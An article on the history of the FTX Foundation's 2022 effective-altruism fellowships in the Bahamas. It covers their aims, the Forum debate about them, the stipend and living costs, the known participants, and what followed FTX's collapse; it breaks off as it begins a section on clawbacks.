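# The FTX EA Fellowships in the Bahamas, 2022

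## Why FTX wanted effective altruists in the Bahamas

The FTX EA Fellowships were a short-lived programme that brought effective altruists to the Bahamas in 2022. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced them in October 2021. The foundation offered travel, housing, a workspace and $10,000 to people who would continue their existing work from the Bahamas for up to six months, starting in January 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November.

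### The movement and the company

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time and money, and to act on the answer. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) traces the name to the end of 2011, when the people behind two young organisations set up a joint charity and named it the Centre for Effective Altruism. One organisation, Giving What We Can, encouraged its members to give away at least a tenth of their income, and the other, 80,000 Hours, gave career advice. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre, also promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a rich donor can pay several people who are better suited to the direct work.

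Sam Bankman-Fried heard this argument from MacAskill as a student at MIT, in 2012 according to Fortune (2022) and in 2013 according to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried*. He joined the trading firm Jane Street in 2014 and says he gave away about half his salary. In 2017, after working briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. According to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022), the idea arose in conversations among effective altruists about the quickest way to raise money for the cause. Tara Mac Aulay and a handful of other EAs set the firm up with him. Two of the movement's donors financed it, with Luke Ding lending $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lending $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. FTX, an exchange where customers traded with one another, followed in 2019.

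Caroline Ellison, who would answer applicants' questions about the fellowships, took much the same path. According to *Caroline Ellison* (Rubin, 2023), she discovered effective altruism at Stanford, met Bankman-Fried at Jane Street and joined Alameda in March 2018. By the autumn of 2021 she was Alameda's co-chief executive.

The foundation was newer than either company. FTX launched it on 8 February 2021 and promised it 1% of the exchange's net fee revenue, according to The Block's *Crypto exchange FTX to donate 1% of fee revenue to charities* (2021). Bankman-Fried expected $400 million in fees that year, so the promise came to roughly $4 million. The fellowships began before the foundation's much better-known grant programme for humanity's long-term prospects, the FTX Future Fund, which launched in late February 2022 according to the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site.

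### The move to Nassau

FTX was itself new to the Bahamas. On 20 September 2021, FTX (2021) announced that the Securities Commission of The Bahamas had registered its local subsidiary under the DARE Act, a 2020 law on digital assets and exchanges. Four days later, a spokesperson confirmed that the headquarters had left Hong Kong, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Moves Headquarters From Hong Kong to Bahamas* (2021).

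Bankman-Fried said FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas because of regulation, crediting the "proactive stance" of the Bahamian authorities in Blockworks' *Bankman-Fried Says FTX No Longer Calls Hong Kong ‘Home’. Here’s Why*. The same article gave equal weight to Hong Kong's quarantine rules, which then required arrivals from the United States, Britain and most of Europe to isolate for 21 days, even if vaccinated. In *The Bahamas pulled out all the stops* (Schwartz, 2022), law professor Yesha Yadav later pointed to a less flattering attraction, that the Bahamas would have allowed highly leveraged derivatives trading that the United States would not.

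FTX chose the Bahamas for business reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The plan for a community there came a month later.

### The stated aims

In a brief announcement on 25 October, *FTX EA Fellowships*, the FTX Foundation (2021) said it was looking to "support people doing exciting work" and to "kickstart an EA community in the Bahamas". It did not explain either aim or how they were related. It could have funded exciting work wherever people already lived, so requiring them to move makes sense mainly as a way to build the community. Commenting on the post the same day, JP Addison also read the offer as a way to get people to do their work from the Bahamas, rather than an attempt to pay for the work in full.

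Bankman-Fried came closest to explaining why a donor would want people in one place in an interview of 6 January 2022, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He argued that a new charitable project needs funding, founders, employees and ideas to "come together at the same place and the same time". He thought the money and the people often both existed but were never brought together, because nobody had planted a flag and announced that the project was happening. Once somebody did, everyone would turn up. He was talking about projects in general and did not mention the fellowships, and his example of a place to plant the flag was Redwood City, California. His argument is a decent one for bringing people together, but it does not explain why FTX would choose Nassau.

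### Ellison's case for the Bahamas

Michael Dickens asked in the comments what the motivation was for building an EA community in the Bahamas. Ellison's reply of 26 October, a few short paragraphs long, is the fullest explanation that anyone at FTX or Alameda gave in the FTX Foundation thread.

Ellison wrote that FTX had moved because the Bahamas was "basically the first country in the world" with a comprehensive framework for regulating crypto, and because its government seemed keen on technology and on cutting red tape. The claim to be first is too strong. Appleby's *Bermuda Introduces Digital Asset Business Act 2018* (2018) records that both chambers of Bermuda's legislature had approved a digital asset law by June 2018. Carey Olsen's *Bermuda digital assets* (2025) calls that regime the world's first fully comprehensive one, though Carey Olsen is a law firm that sells advice on Bermudian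 law and so has an interest in praising it. Ellison's claim may still hold if Bermuda, a British territory, is not counted as a country. A month earlier, Bankman-Fried had more cautiously described the Bahamas' DARE Act as one of the world's few such laws. The regulations help explain why an exchange would move to the Bahamas, but not why it would want the fellows there, since the likely fellows Ellison named included doctoral students and organisers of university EA groups, who had no use for a crypto licence.

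Her next reason was political. The country is fairly small, and she thought that if many EAs moved there, the movement might become "a somewhat influential force". She did not say what the influence would be for. She also saw a decent chance that more crypto firms would come and make the country a financial technology hub. The foundation planned to take 10 to 25 people in the first round, too few to have much influence by themselves, so any influence would have had to come mostly from FTX's money. This is roughly what happened in 2022. According to Schwartz, FTX's spending and donations won over the government. The prime minister joined Bankman-Fried at the groundbreaking for a $60 million headquarters that was never built. The forecast about other crypto firms was also right to a small extent, as the exchange OKX opened a Nassau office in November 2022, the month FTX failed.

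The remaining attractions were easy travel to the United States, low tax and beaches. Miami is about half an hour away by air, which was an advantage for people with American colleagues, though hardly a unique one. When Addison mentioned the convenient time zone, another commenter, Linch, replied that Florida and other Caribbean countries shared it. Low tax matters to a company and to staff who settle, but it probably did little for a fellow staying six months at most.

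Ellison openly acknowledged that housing and living costs were "pretty high", that crime was too, and that transport and amenities were not the best. She said people made many of the same complaints about the San Francisco Bay Area, where a large part of the movement already lived, and guessed that the benefits were worth it. But people put up with the Bay Area's drawbacks to be near its companies and researchers, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

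In March 2022, during the first fellows' season, four Forum users made this point more systematically in *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* (mariushobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues, 2022). They listed criteria for a hub in rough order of importance. A local culture with like-minded people and useful outsiders to work with came first, followed by quality of life, business regulation, closeness to governments that matter, and research institutions. Visas, time zone, language and safety from war ranked lower. They concluded that the Bahamas failed many of the criteria and was not a good long-term choice, though they did not score it on each one. By their criteria, Ellison's case is strong on regulation and time zone. The drawbacks she admitted concern quality of life, and she did not address research or outside collaborators. The main attraction of the Bahamas was FTX's presence, which was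 a good reason to visit, but settling there because of it was risky.

### The objections

The first challenge in the thread came within a day, when a commenter called MelDHerv questioned the source of the money and asked how the foundation reconciled crypto's energy use with EA's goals on climate change. Another user, Pablo, replied with a link. According to the EA Forum, FTX's foundation had launched a programme in July 2021 to make the company carbon-neutral by the end of the year. The programme addressed FTX's own footprint, but MelDHerv had asked about the crypto business as a whole. Nobody in the thread in 2021 asked whether FTX's finances were sound.

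On 26 October, Ian David Moss replied to Ellison with a concern about relations with Bahamians. Moss feared a "town/gown" dynamic, like that between many universities and their towns, in which newcomers and locals hardly mix and trouble builds up over time. Moss wanted any EA community in the Bahamas to include Bahamians. Some readers downvoted the comment. Another commenter replied that a small, apolitical group whose members rotated in and out would resemble tourism and cause little friction. But if many people settled and tried to shape elections or the economy, opponents could easily portray the issue as Bahamians against outsiders, and the friendly policies might not last. To prevent this, the commenter suggested inviting local students and young professionals from the start.

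By this reasoning, the fellowships would be harmless, since they involved 10 to 25 people on short stays. But the foundation's larger plan was to start a community, and Ellison had just named political influence as one of the attractions, so it was the kind of case in which the commenter expected conflict. The surviving copies of the thread contain no answer to Moss from Ellison or the foundation. Someone else noted that Alameda's staff page listed two traders from Hong Kong, presumably hired during its years there, and took this as a sign that the company was aware of the issue.

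There was some better evidence of goodwill. Blockworks' *FTX to Establish ‘Substantial Presence’ in the Bahamas* reported that FTX had said in September that it meant to hire Bahamians in finance, marketing and software. The company also gave $1.4 million worth of masks and Covid tests, and Bankman-Fried paid for a free gospel concert in aid of hurricane relief, according to Fortune (2022). Jobs would have brought some contact between the two groups, which donations need not do. Meanwhile, *Behind the scenes of how ‘effective altruism’ went to die* (Chow, 2024) describes the company's senior people living in the Albany, a resort with a golf course, a yacht marina and restaurants closed to the public. Chow writes about FTX staff, not fellows, so this shows only the setting fellows would arrive in. Still, Moss's worry looks well founded, and nobody in the thread refuted it. After FTX collapsed,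 a critic made the point more harshly, calling it neocolonialism.

The angriest comment came a month later, on 26 November, from a user called akberkhan. They thought it "insanely tone-deaf" for a movement that claimed moral rigour to pay people to work remotely from the Bahamas "because it's crypto-friendly". They added that people who claim to carry a great moral burden must take great pains over how they behave, and that the ridicule and charges of hypocrisy would be deserved.

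Two replies in the FTX Foundation thread took this on. Frederik, writing on 28 November, objected to the tone and then made a point about ownership: effective altruism is not a single agent that controls its parts, and FTX could spend its own money as it liked. Even if everyone on the Forum thought the idea stupid, they could not stop it. This is right about who had the power to decide. It does not touch the complaint about appearances, because the programme carried the movement's name and an outsider would hardly stop to ask whose budget it came from. Frederik half-conceded as much, allowing that the warm reception of the post might count as wider support. (The announcement's vote score stands at +174.)

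Frederik had better support for the claim that FTX went to the Bahamas because of the crypto rules, and then wanted EAs there because that was where FTX was. The September reports support this order of events, which answers the oddest part of akberkhan's charge, that altruists had picked an island for its crypto laws. Frederik also asked for an argument against the scheme on its merits, which akberkhan had not given.

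Linch's answer, a day later, was more good-humoured. Linch was keen to go and happy to subsidise others, but agreed that it looked "really funny" from outside and that EAs might reasonably laugh at themselves. Linch argued that the movement lacked the strategic clarity to know what to do and enough people to do the things it was fairly sure about. Building a community next to the richest company in EA seemed a reasonable bet for improving both. Linch did not think the movement was held back by a lack of small donations, publicity or the appearance of moral rigour.

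Bankman-Fried's January interview on Conversations with Tyler partly supports this. He agreed that people who can start a project and drive it were probably among the scarcest things in the movement, but thought others went too far in saying it was no longer short of money. Linch did not explain how living near a crypto exchange would make anyone's strategy clearer. Nor did he address akberkhan's opening point, that it was difficult to recommend effective altruism to friends. If the movement was short of people, a programme that embarrassed its members in front of possible recruits could worsen the shortage. The programme might still have been worth running, but nobody in the thread tried to weigh the benefit of bringing people together against the risk of putting others off.

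## What was offered and how fellows were chosen

### The package

The FTX Foundation promised each fellow travel to and from the Bahamas, housing there for up to six months, an EA coworking space and a stipend of $10,000. It did not describe the housing, and when a commenter asked what it looked like, nobody in the thread replied. Ellison wrote that she hadn't decided on a minimum stay and would work around people's other commitments.

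Different lengths of stay make the stipend harder to judge. Spread over six months, $10,000 comes to about $1,667 a month, but over two months it is $5,000 a month, which is closer to a salary. Neither the announcement nor Ellison's comments covered whether a shorter stay meant a smaller stipend.

The foundation wanted people "already working on EA jobs or projects" that they could do from the Bahamas. A fellow would therefore normally arrive with a salary, a grant or savings, and the stipend would come on top. Not everyone read the offer that way. About two hours after the announcement, the commenter deluks917 asked why the pay was so low when the movement had plenty of money, and noted that moving for six months is expensive for many people. Another commenter, alexrjl, answered that with free travel, housing and office space, a fellow would have little to buy except food. Ryan Carey asked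 whether the $10,000 wasn't in addition to the salary that a fellow's employer would keep paying. Ellison wrote that the foundation intended the money for expenses beyond travel, housing and an office, which fits Carey's reading, though she never discussed salaries directly.

A commenter called Halffull objected that people can work on an EA project without having an employer. David Manheim suggested that such people apply to EA Funds, a separate grantmaker within the movement, and tell FTX that they were still looking for funding. He thought FTX was not the best group to evaluate EA projects anyway. It seems sensible for one funder to pay for the work and the other for the location, but applicants risked winning the fellowship and not the grant.

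### Applying

Applicants had three weeks, until 15 November 2021, to fill in an online form. After an initial review, the foundation might invite them to a video interview. It promised responses by 1 December and housing from January, and it planned to accept 10 to 25 people in the first round, depending on interest and capacity. This was the default schedule, but the foundation said it was happy to take applications at other times or accept people who could only move later. It had a separate form for people who didn't need a fellowship but might want to "hang out in the Bahamas", and listed no benefits for them.

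The application process was rather disorganized. At first, nobody outside FTX could access either form, but the foundation fixed this within half an hour. On 3 November two people reported that the email address for questions was rejecting messages, and Ellison replied two days later that it should now work. Some applicants got no confirmation and wondered whether to apply again.

On 14 November, Ellison wrote that the number and quality of the applications had been a pleasant surprise and that reading them would take some time, but she still planned to reply to everyone by 1 December. On 2 December, she wrote that everyone should have heard back with a yes, a no or an invitation to interview. Some decisions were still open because interviews were continuing.

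Also on 2 December, Ellison told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had asked when to visit, that fellows would start arriving in about six weeks. She expected the most people to be there from late January to late May. Because of the delay, anyone still waiting for an interview would have had little more than a month to arrange the move, unless they chose to come later.

David Reinstein asked about visas in October and got no answer in the thread. One obvious route was the government's remote-work permit, the Bahamas Extended Access Travel Stay (BEATS), which lasts a year, has no minimum stay and takes about five days to process. It costs $1,025 for a professional and $525 for a student, and applicants need medical insurance. Remote workers also attach a letter from their employer or proof of self-employment, which people with existing jobs could easily supply. Nobody has published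 which permit the fellows used or who paid for it.

The foundation had called this "Round 1", but it did not reply in the thread to a question about how likely further rounds were. Another person applied after the deadline and asked on 28 November whether the foundation could still consider the application. In June 2022, Gina Stuessy asked whether the fellowships were still running and whether FTX would support week-long staff retreats for small remote organisations. The foundation did not reply publicly to either person, though it may well have answered by email. Readers of the thread could not tell whether the offer was still open.

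### The criteria and the reviewers

Siebe Rozendal asked on the first day what sort of work the foundation would find exciting enough to accept, and what criteria it would use. Ellison replied that this was partly undecided and "a bit experimental". She then gave examples of people the fellowship might suit:

- people writing a PhD or doing research that they could do remotely
- organisers of EA groups who wanted to work alongside each other in person
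- startup founders looking for some distance from their current routines

These examples mostly describe people who could easily move. They don't mention any cause, such as AI safety research or global poverty, or any standard of achievement, so applicants would have learned little about how strong their work had to be. Some of the examples also fit the plan for a community better than others. Group organisers had the clearest reason to want other EAs around them, but much of their work is hard to do from another country because it happens where the group meets. A founder who wanted a change of routine could have found one almost anywhere.

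Reinstein thought the offer would be extremely attractive if it allowed people to work together intensively for three to six months, especially teams whose members usually work remotely. This would have suited the community aim better. Ellison did not respond to the suggestion in the thread. The announcement did not rule out colleagues applying together, but it made no provision for them.

Applicants had to be doing EA work already, which probably made selection easier for a foundation less than a year old. An employer, university or grantmaker would often have assessed them before FTX saw their applications. This would have helped less with people living on their savings, whose projects might not have been assessed by anyone else.

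Linch said twice in November that the chief executive of a billion-dollar trading firm was personally reviewing applications. This was almost certainly Ellison, though Linch didn't name her. She had shared the job only since about October 2021, according to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. By the time FTX failed, she, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made up the foundation's board, according to Fortune (2022). Ellison wrote "we" when she described the review, so she may have had help, but she didn't name anyone else.

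Linch found the situation a bit weird, and argued that because someone so senior was choosing so few fellows, nobody who got an offer should turn it down over money. It is also a little worrying that the decisions seem to have depended heavily on the judgement of someone who had just started jointly running a trading firm and had not settled her criteria. This is not unreasonable for 10 to 25 places, since a small funder can read the forms and talk to the promising candidates. But outsiders can't check whether the foundation favoured people it already knew.

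The foundation never published the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or any scoring method. Ellison's pleasant surprise shows only that more people applied than she had expected. The Future Fund later published an update on its own grants but explicitly left out "a range of other FTX Foundation activities".

### What $10,000 would cover

Ellison admitted on the first day that the $10,000 "wasn't chosen super carefully". She offered to do some calculations and increase it if that seemed helpful, but she didn't announce an increase in the thread.

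The stipend was comfortable by local standards. Archer, Hogg and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A Living Wage for The Bahamas* that a family of four on New Providence, Nassau's island, needed $4,400 a month for a basic but decent life, including housing. They put the minimum wage at about $900 a month. A fellow staying six months would have had nearly twice the minimum wage, with no rent to pay in Nassau.

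The housing may have been worth more than the cash. For *How Much Does It Cost to Be Middle Class in The Bahamas?*, Archer (2024) collected rents on New Providence in March 2022, during the first fellows' season. They ran from $800 a month for an unfurnished unit to $3,000 in Cable Beach, and from $3,000 to $8,000 in the upper-middle range. At any rent above $1,667 a month, six months in a whole unit would have been worth more than the stipend.

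These rents also allow a rough estimate of the programme's cost. Frederik, who defended the programme in the thread, guessed "a few million" dollars and admitted making the number up. Stipends for 25 fellows would come to $250,000, and 25 separate homes at $8,000 a month would add $1.2 million over six months. Travel and the office would add to this, but the first round probably cost less than Frederik guessed.

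The commenters argued mainly about food prices. On 10 November, Linch reported that a friend who had visited found groceries and restaurants 20 to 50% more expensive than in the San Francisco Bay Area. Pablo replied that on a price-comparison website, groceries were about 22% cheaper in Nassau than in San Francisco and restaurants about 6% cheaper. Linch trusted the friend more than the website. Larks suggested that both could be right, because foreigners may buy different things from locals. Stefan Schubert then linked to two more sites, and Pablo pointed out that on one of them, which uses data from expatriates, food cost about the same in both cities.

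Pablo proposed a bet, and Linch offered to bet up to $250 at even odds that a survey of fellows from the Bay Area would find their meals more expensive in the Bahamas. By then Linch had lowered the probability that the friend's range was right from 60% to 35%. Pablo decided that his estimates would be more useful to applicants than a public bet. His best guess was that food cost about the same in both places, with a 90% chance that Nassau was less than 50% more expensive. Nobody posted a survey in the thread. Equal prices and a moderate premium both look plausible, but the friend's upper figure looks too high for someone who cooked at home.

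Nobody worked out how much this mattered to a fellow, and no fellow's budget is public, so the two cases below use assumed figures. In both, a researcher in the Bay Area spends $2,000 a month on rent, $800 on food and $500 on everything else. In Nassau, food costs between the same and 50% more, other spending stays at $500, and the researcher pays $1,025 for a BEATS permit. One researcher is salaried and takes home $5,000 a month throughout, while the other is self-funded and has no income. Both cases ignore tax on the stipend. The food budget is well above the $408 a month per person implied by Archer's figures for a middle-class family in March 2024, but those figures are for a modest diet eaten at home.

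| Over six months | Stays in the Bay Area | Goes to Nassau and stops paying rent at home | Goes to Nassau and keeps paying rent at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $19,800 | $8,825 to $11,225 | $20,825 to $23,225 |
| Stipend | none | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Salaried researcher saves | $10,200 | $28,775 to $31,175 | $16,775 to $19,175 |
| Self-funded researcher's savings change by | −$19,800 | −$1,225 to +$1,175 | −$13,225 to −$10,825 |

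On these assumptions, the salaried researcher gains from going, even while paying rent on an empty flat. The self-funded researcher gains the same amount but must cover any shortfall from savings. If they can stop paying rent at home, the stipend roughly covers six months of living costs, which supports JP Addison's comment that the offer could potentially eliminate a self-funded person's "cash burn". If they have to keep paying it, their savings still shrink by more than $10,000.

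In this example, the argument over food was therefore about at most $2,400, while rent at home makes a difference of $12,000. Michael Dickens made a similar point when he asked whether housing wasn't more relevant than groceries. Pablo answered that FTX was providing the housing, so its cost didn't matter to applicants. That is right about rent in Nassau, but a tenant who couldn't sublet would still have had to pay rent at home.

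On 18 November, Linch personally offered to cover the gap. Any accepted fellow who found the Bahamas prohibitively expensive could write to him with how much they needed and by when. He would try to reimburse them within reason, and put the probability at 83%. He hoped that the FTX Foundation, EA Funds or someone else would eventually cover the cost, and would otherwise pay it himself. In reply to a question from AronM, an applicant who lived in Berlin on less than $1,000 a month including rent, Linch said the offer would still hold for someone who moved in January and discovered after a week that six months would cost too much.

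The offer was generous, though Linch admitted that it might apply to nobody, and nobody in the thread reported taking it up. It came three days after the application deadline, so it could reassure people who had already applied but was too late for most of those put off by the cost.

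## Who came and how they lived and worked

The foundation planned to take 10 to 25 fellows, but no list of them has been found, nor any count of how many accepted. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, is the only person found to have said publicly that he held a fellowship, though others may well have mentioned it in a profile or a CV.

The comments on the announcement give little evidence of who went. Several people wrote that they had applied, and Linch was considering going, but none of them later reported in the FTX Foundation thread that they had made the trip. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked when to visit, which shows only that he was considering it.

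### Nuño Sempere

Sempere writes in his EA Forum profile that he spent a while in the Bahamas on the fellowship and also did a good deal of work for the FTX Foundation. He mentions this under his job at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he researched forecasting and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority. He also built Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers predictions from many platforms.

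He also forecast with a team called Samotsvety, which won the CSET-Foretell competition. His profile quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying the team's relative Brier score was about twice as good as the runner-up's. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The relative version compares forecasters with one another.

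Sempere fits the foundation's stated criteria well. He had a job in the movement that he could do from a laptop. He had been a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 and had later received a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, so both organisations had assessed him before FTX did. His case alone can't show whether the other fellows had similar backgrounds.

His work for the foundation is more surprising, because the fellowship was meant to support people's existing projects. He doesn't say what the work was, whether the foundation paid him for it or whether he did it in Nassau, only that it later went to waste. The foundation did have large ambitions for forecasting. When the Future Fund launched, its project ideas included new prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and an institute where excellent forecasters could forecast for a living. It also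 suggested that top forecasters take a hundred important charts from the statistics site Our World in Data and extend them by up to a century.

He commented on these plans around the start of March 2022, in the middle of the first fellows' season. He noted that the fund was moving quickly and thought the deadline for its competition for project ideas was too short. He hoped it would back small, nimble forecasting projects instead of large established ones, and expected FTX's money to shape the whole forecasting community. He would have liked the fund to pay for an entirely new set of forecasting institutions but thought it probably wouldn't.

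It is unclear whether he was in Nassau when he wrote this, or had yet done any work for the foundation. Still, it suggests that a person who accepted FTX's hospitality was willing to gently criticise its plans in public. It also shows that a fellow could have a professional interest in where the foundation's grants went.

We found no AI safety researcher who says they held a fellowship. This is only weak evidence that none did, since Sempere's mention of his is one sentence in a long profile and similar mentions would be easy to miss.

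### Visitors

The foundation had a separate form for people who wanted to visit without a fellowship. *A personal reflection on SBF* describes a visit in early 2022, though nothing links its author to the form. The author, who was connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, was in the Bahamas "for other business" and dropped in at the FTX offices to see people associated with the Future Fund. At least some of the foundation's grantmaking staff therefore spent time in the exchange's offices. The author apparently didn't talk to Bankman-Fried in Nassau, since their next recorded meeting was in Washington, D.C.

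Linch wrote in November 2021 that some colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, were considering an informal work retreat in the Bahamas, but did not say in the FTX Foundation thread whether it took place. The friend who had complained of expensive groceries otherwise came back with "very positive things to say" about both the country and FTX.

By April 2022 the visits were well known enough to be cited as an example of extravagance. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) described people questioning the movement's spending on transatlantic flights and student weekends, even before they had heard about "the Bahamas visitor programme". The announcement had promised visitors nothing, and no terms for them have surfaced. The foundation may have decided later to pay some of their costs, or Rosenfeld may have used the phrase loosely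 to mean the fellowships.

### The season

Ellison advised Yudkowsky to come between February and April, because there would be less "infrastructure" before the fellows arrived. The weather was best from December to March and worst from June to September, when hurricanes were a risk.

A fellow who arrived in mid-January and stayed the full six months would have left in mid-July, well into the hurricane season. Ellison's forecast that numbers would be highest until late May suggests that she expected many people to leave before mid-July. Short stays would have made the community smaller on any given day. If all the stays fell within the four months from late January to late May, 25 fellows staying three months each would have meant an average of about 19 there at a time, and 10 fellows staying two months each would have meant an average of five.

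In March, though, mariushobbhahn and colleagues wrote, without giving a number, that "a lot of EAs" were suddenly living temporarily in the Bahamas. Unless the foundation took many more fellows than planned, that group probably also included visitors and the EAs who worked for FTX, Alameda and the foundation.

One post concluded that many EAs were very willing to move if the outcome justified it. This seems too strong, because FTX was paying for the fellows' travel and housing, and nobody had to stay. The post also recommended that anyone starting a hub set up a group house and a coworking space, make it easy to visit and perhaps pay visitors' costs. FTX had offered much of this from the beginning. The Bahamas season is better evidence that a rich funder can gather people quickly than that those people would have moved without the funding.

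### Housing and workspace

No first-hand description of the fellows' housing, coworking space, events or ordinary days has come to light. On 18 January 2022, about when the first fellows were due, Lauren Reid asked in the FTX Foundation thread where the community was centred and whether the workspace was close to the accommodation. Reid, a doctor in Canada, was thinking of bringing her family the following winter. She also asked about schools and suggested appointing a local contact who could tell newcomers where to find a dentist, a haircut or a babysitter, but nobody replied in the thread.

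The best clue to the housing is a post the organisation Nonlinear published in December 2023, which mentioned in passing EAs living and working in "FTX condos". Nonlinear was writing as a party to a dispute, and "EAs" could cover fellows, visitors or FTX's own staff. If fellows were among them, some people probably worked where they lived, at least part of the time. If FTX already owned the condos, its cash costs would have been lower than market rents suggest.

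The workspace is harder to pin down, because Nassau had several shared offices connected with crypto and none of the descriptions of them mentions EA fellows:

- FTX and Alameda had offices a few steps apart in a compound that also housed crypto developers, according to Fortune. This was at the Veridian Corporate Center, where FTX had spent at least $10 million on office space and was also landlord to other crypto companies, as Fortune (2024) reported.
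- Serum, a decentralised exchange that Bankman-Fried founded, had recently opened a coworking space next to the FTX offices for visiting developers, according to CoinDesk's *Wall Street Goes Crypto in the Bahamas* (2022).
- Crypto Isle was a coworking space in Nassau for blockchain investors and entrepreneurs, whose community manager spoke to the press after the collapse, in a report carried by IOL.

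The address of the EA coworking space is unknown. It may have been in or near the FTX compound, which would have been convenient for FTX because it already had offices there, but photographs and descriptions of these other places are not reliable evidence of where the fellows worked.

### How FTX's own people lived

Much more is known about FTX's employees. Days after the bankruptcy filing, a lawyer for FTX told a Delaware court that the group had spent nearly $300 million on property, largely homes and holiday properties for senior staff (CoinDesk, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Trial May Be Over*, 2023). Fortune (2024) describes later efforts to sell 52 condos that Bankman-Fried and his associates had bought. A Nassau appraiser said the buyers had "created their own bubble market" by overpaying.

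The most expensive accommodation was the 12,000-square-foot penthouse where Bankman-Fried lived with a few senior colleagues. It was on the market for $40 million when *FTX inner circle had gilded, isolated lives in Bahamas resort* (Saacks, 2022) reported on it. A woman who spent time with Bankman-Fried's circle told Fortune that the conversations were the most boring ever, between "a bunch of nerds" discussing card games, chess, philosophy and maths. There is no evidence that any fellows were at the penthouse, though they might have felt at home in such conversations.

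Even a generous estimate of the cost of the fellows' housing, $1.2 million, is only 0.4% of what FTX spent on property, so the property figures don't indicate the fellowship's budget. They do suggest why the foundation could treat housing as a minor matter. The cost of housing a couple of dozen guests would have been small for a company that was buying dozens of homes.

The reports on employees are also relevant to Ian David Moss's worry that newcomers and Bahamians would hardly mix. The company had promised jobs in finance, marketing and software, but most of the Bahamians it hired worked in logistics, according to Fortune, travelling around the island at the request of Bankman-Fried and his staff. A former colleague said they worked "around the clock". The offices were on the west side of New Providence, far from downtown Nassau. Stefen Deleveaux, who led the Caribbean Blockchain Association,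 said the company had little interaction with the rest of the island apart from its charity work.

Fellows who lived in FTX housing and worked near its offices would have had few occasions to meet Bahamians because, unlike the company, they had no local staff or business. Some may have tried to meet them anyway. A short stay also gave fellows less chance to do good or harm.

### Depending on one funder

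A fellow who took the whole package got a flight, a home, a desk and spending money from the same source. The foundation also had work for Sempere. Rosenfeld worried about this kind of dependence across the movement. He argued that people are good at finding reasons to believe whatever suits their interests, and that those who receive EA money may find it harder to publish criticism of how funders spend it. His main example was a student who is paid to run a university group and flown to conferences, and so has less reason to question the ideas behind the group.

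Experienced fellows were probably less easily influenced than a first-year student. Many would have had careers in the movement before FTX offered them anything, and a few months in Nassau would not have determined their beliefs. They might still have hesitated to ask awkward questions about their host. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending he described was probably worthwhile, and worried more about how it looked and how it affected people's judgement.

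In the most popular reply to the post, a user called evhub took the opposite view, recalling that effective altruists' reluctance to spend money on retreats, dinners and salaries had at first made them seem less serious about their ideals, because the benefits so often appeared to exceed the costs. This is a fair defence of spending that somebody has weighed up. Rosenfeld had suggested that university groups publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their larger programmes, and the foundation could have done the same for the fellowships. No such analysis has come to light, so sceptics had little besides the location to judge the spending by.

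### Later rounds

The announcement called this the first round of fellowships, and Ellison referred to it in December 2021 as the "current round", so the foundation evidently intended to hold more. At least one family was planning for the winter of 2023. But in June 2022 Gina Stuessy asked for a new application form in a comment on the FTX Foundation thread, which suggests that she couldn't find one, and nobody replied. No announcement of a second round has turned up.

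Some people may have joined between rounds, since the foundation had said it would accept applications at other times. A full second round would probably have come too late, because on the previous year's timetable, applications for January 2023 would have opened in late October 2022 and closed in mid-November, after FTX went bankrupt.

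## What followed the collapse of FTX

### The run and the convictions

FTX collapsed within ten days in November 2022, when most first-round fellows had probably been home for months. On 2 November, CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. The rival exchange Binance also held FTT because it had sold its stake in FTX in 2021 for $2.1 billion in FTT and dollars, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of FTX collapse*. On 6 November, Binance's chief executive said it would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

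Customers took out $5 billion in a single day, according to Fortune (2022). Bankman-Fried blamed poor labelling of accounts. He said he had thought FTX had enough ready money to cover 24 days of average withdrawals, when it had enough for 0.8 days. An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a run by returning them, but Alameda had used billions of dollars of FTX's customer deposits. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX, then examined its books and backed out, according to *Sadly, FTX*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

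The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and William MacAskill, had resigned the day before. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses funding them. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Their statement did not mention the fellowships, but anyone who still had a place in the Bahamas, or had been promised one, presumably lost it.

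*Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (Shroff and Reavis, 2024) records that Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh all pleaded guilty. All three had sat on the foundation's board. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. According to a commenter on *Understanding FTX's crimes*, prosecutors dropped a campaign-finance count because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, but Kaplan took the conduct into account at sentencing. A federal appeals court heard Bankman-Fried's appeal in November 2025.

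Caroline Ellison testified against Sam Bankman-Fried and was sentenced to two years. She entered prison in November 2024, so her term would have ended by November 2026 even without early release.

### Could fellows lose their stipends?

When a company goes bankrupt, the people it paid shortly beforehand have done better than the creditors still waiting to be paid. American bankruptcy law therefore lets the estate, which gathers what is left for the creditors, ask a court to reverse some of the earlier payments. These demands, called clawbacks, take two main forms.

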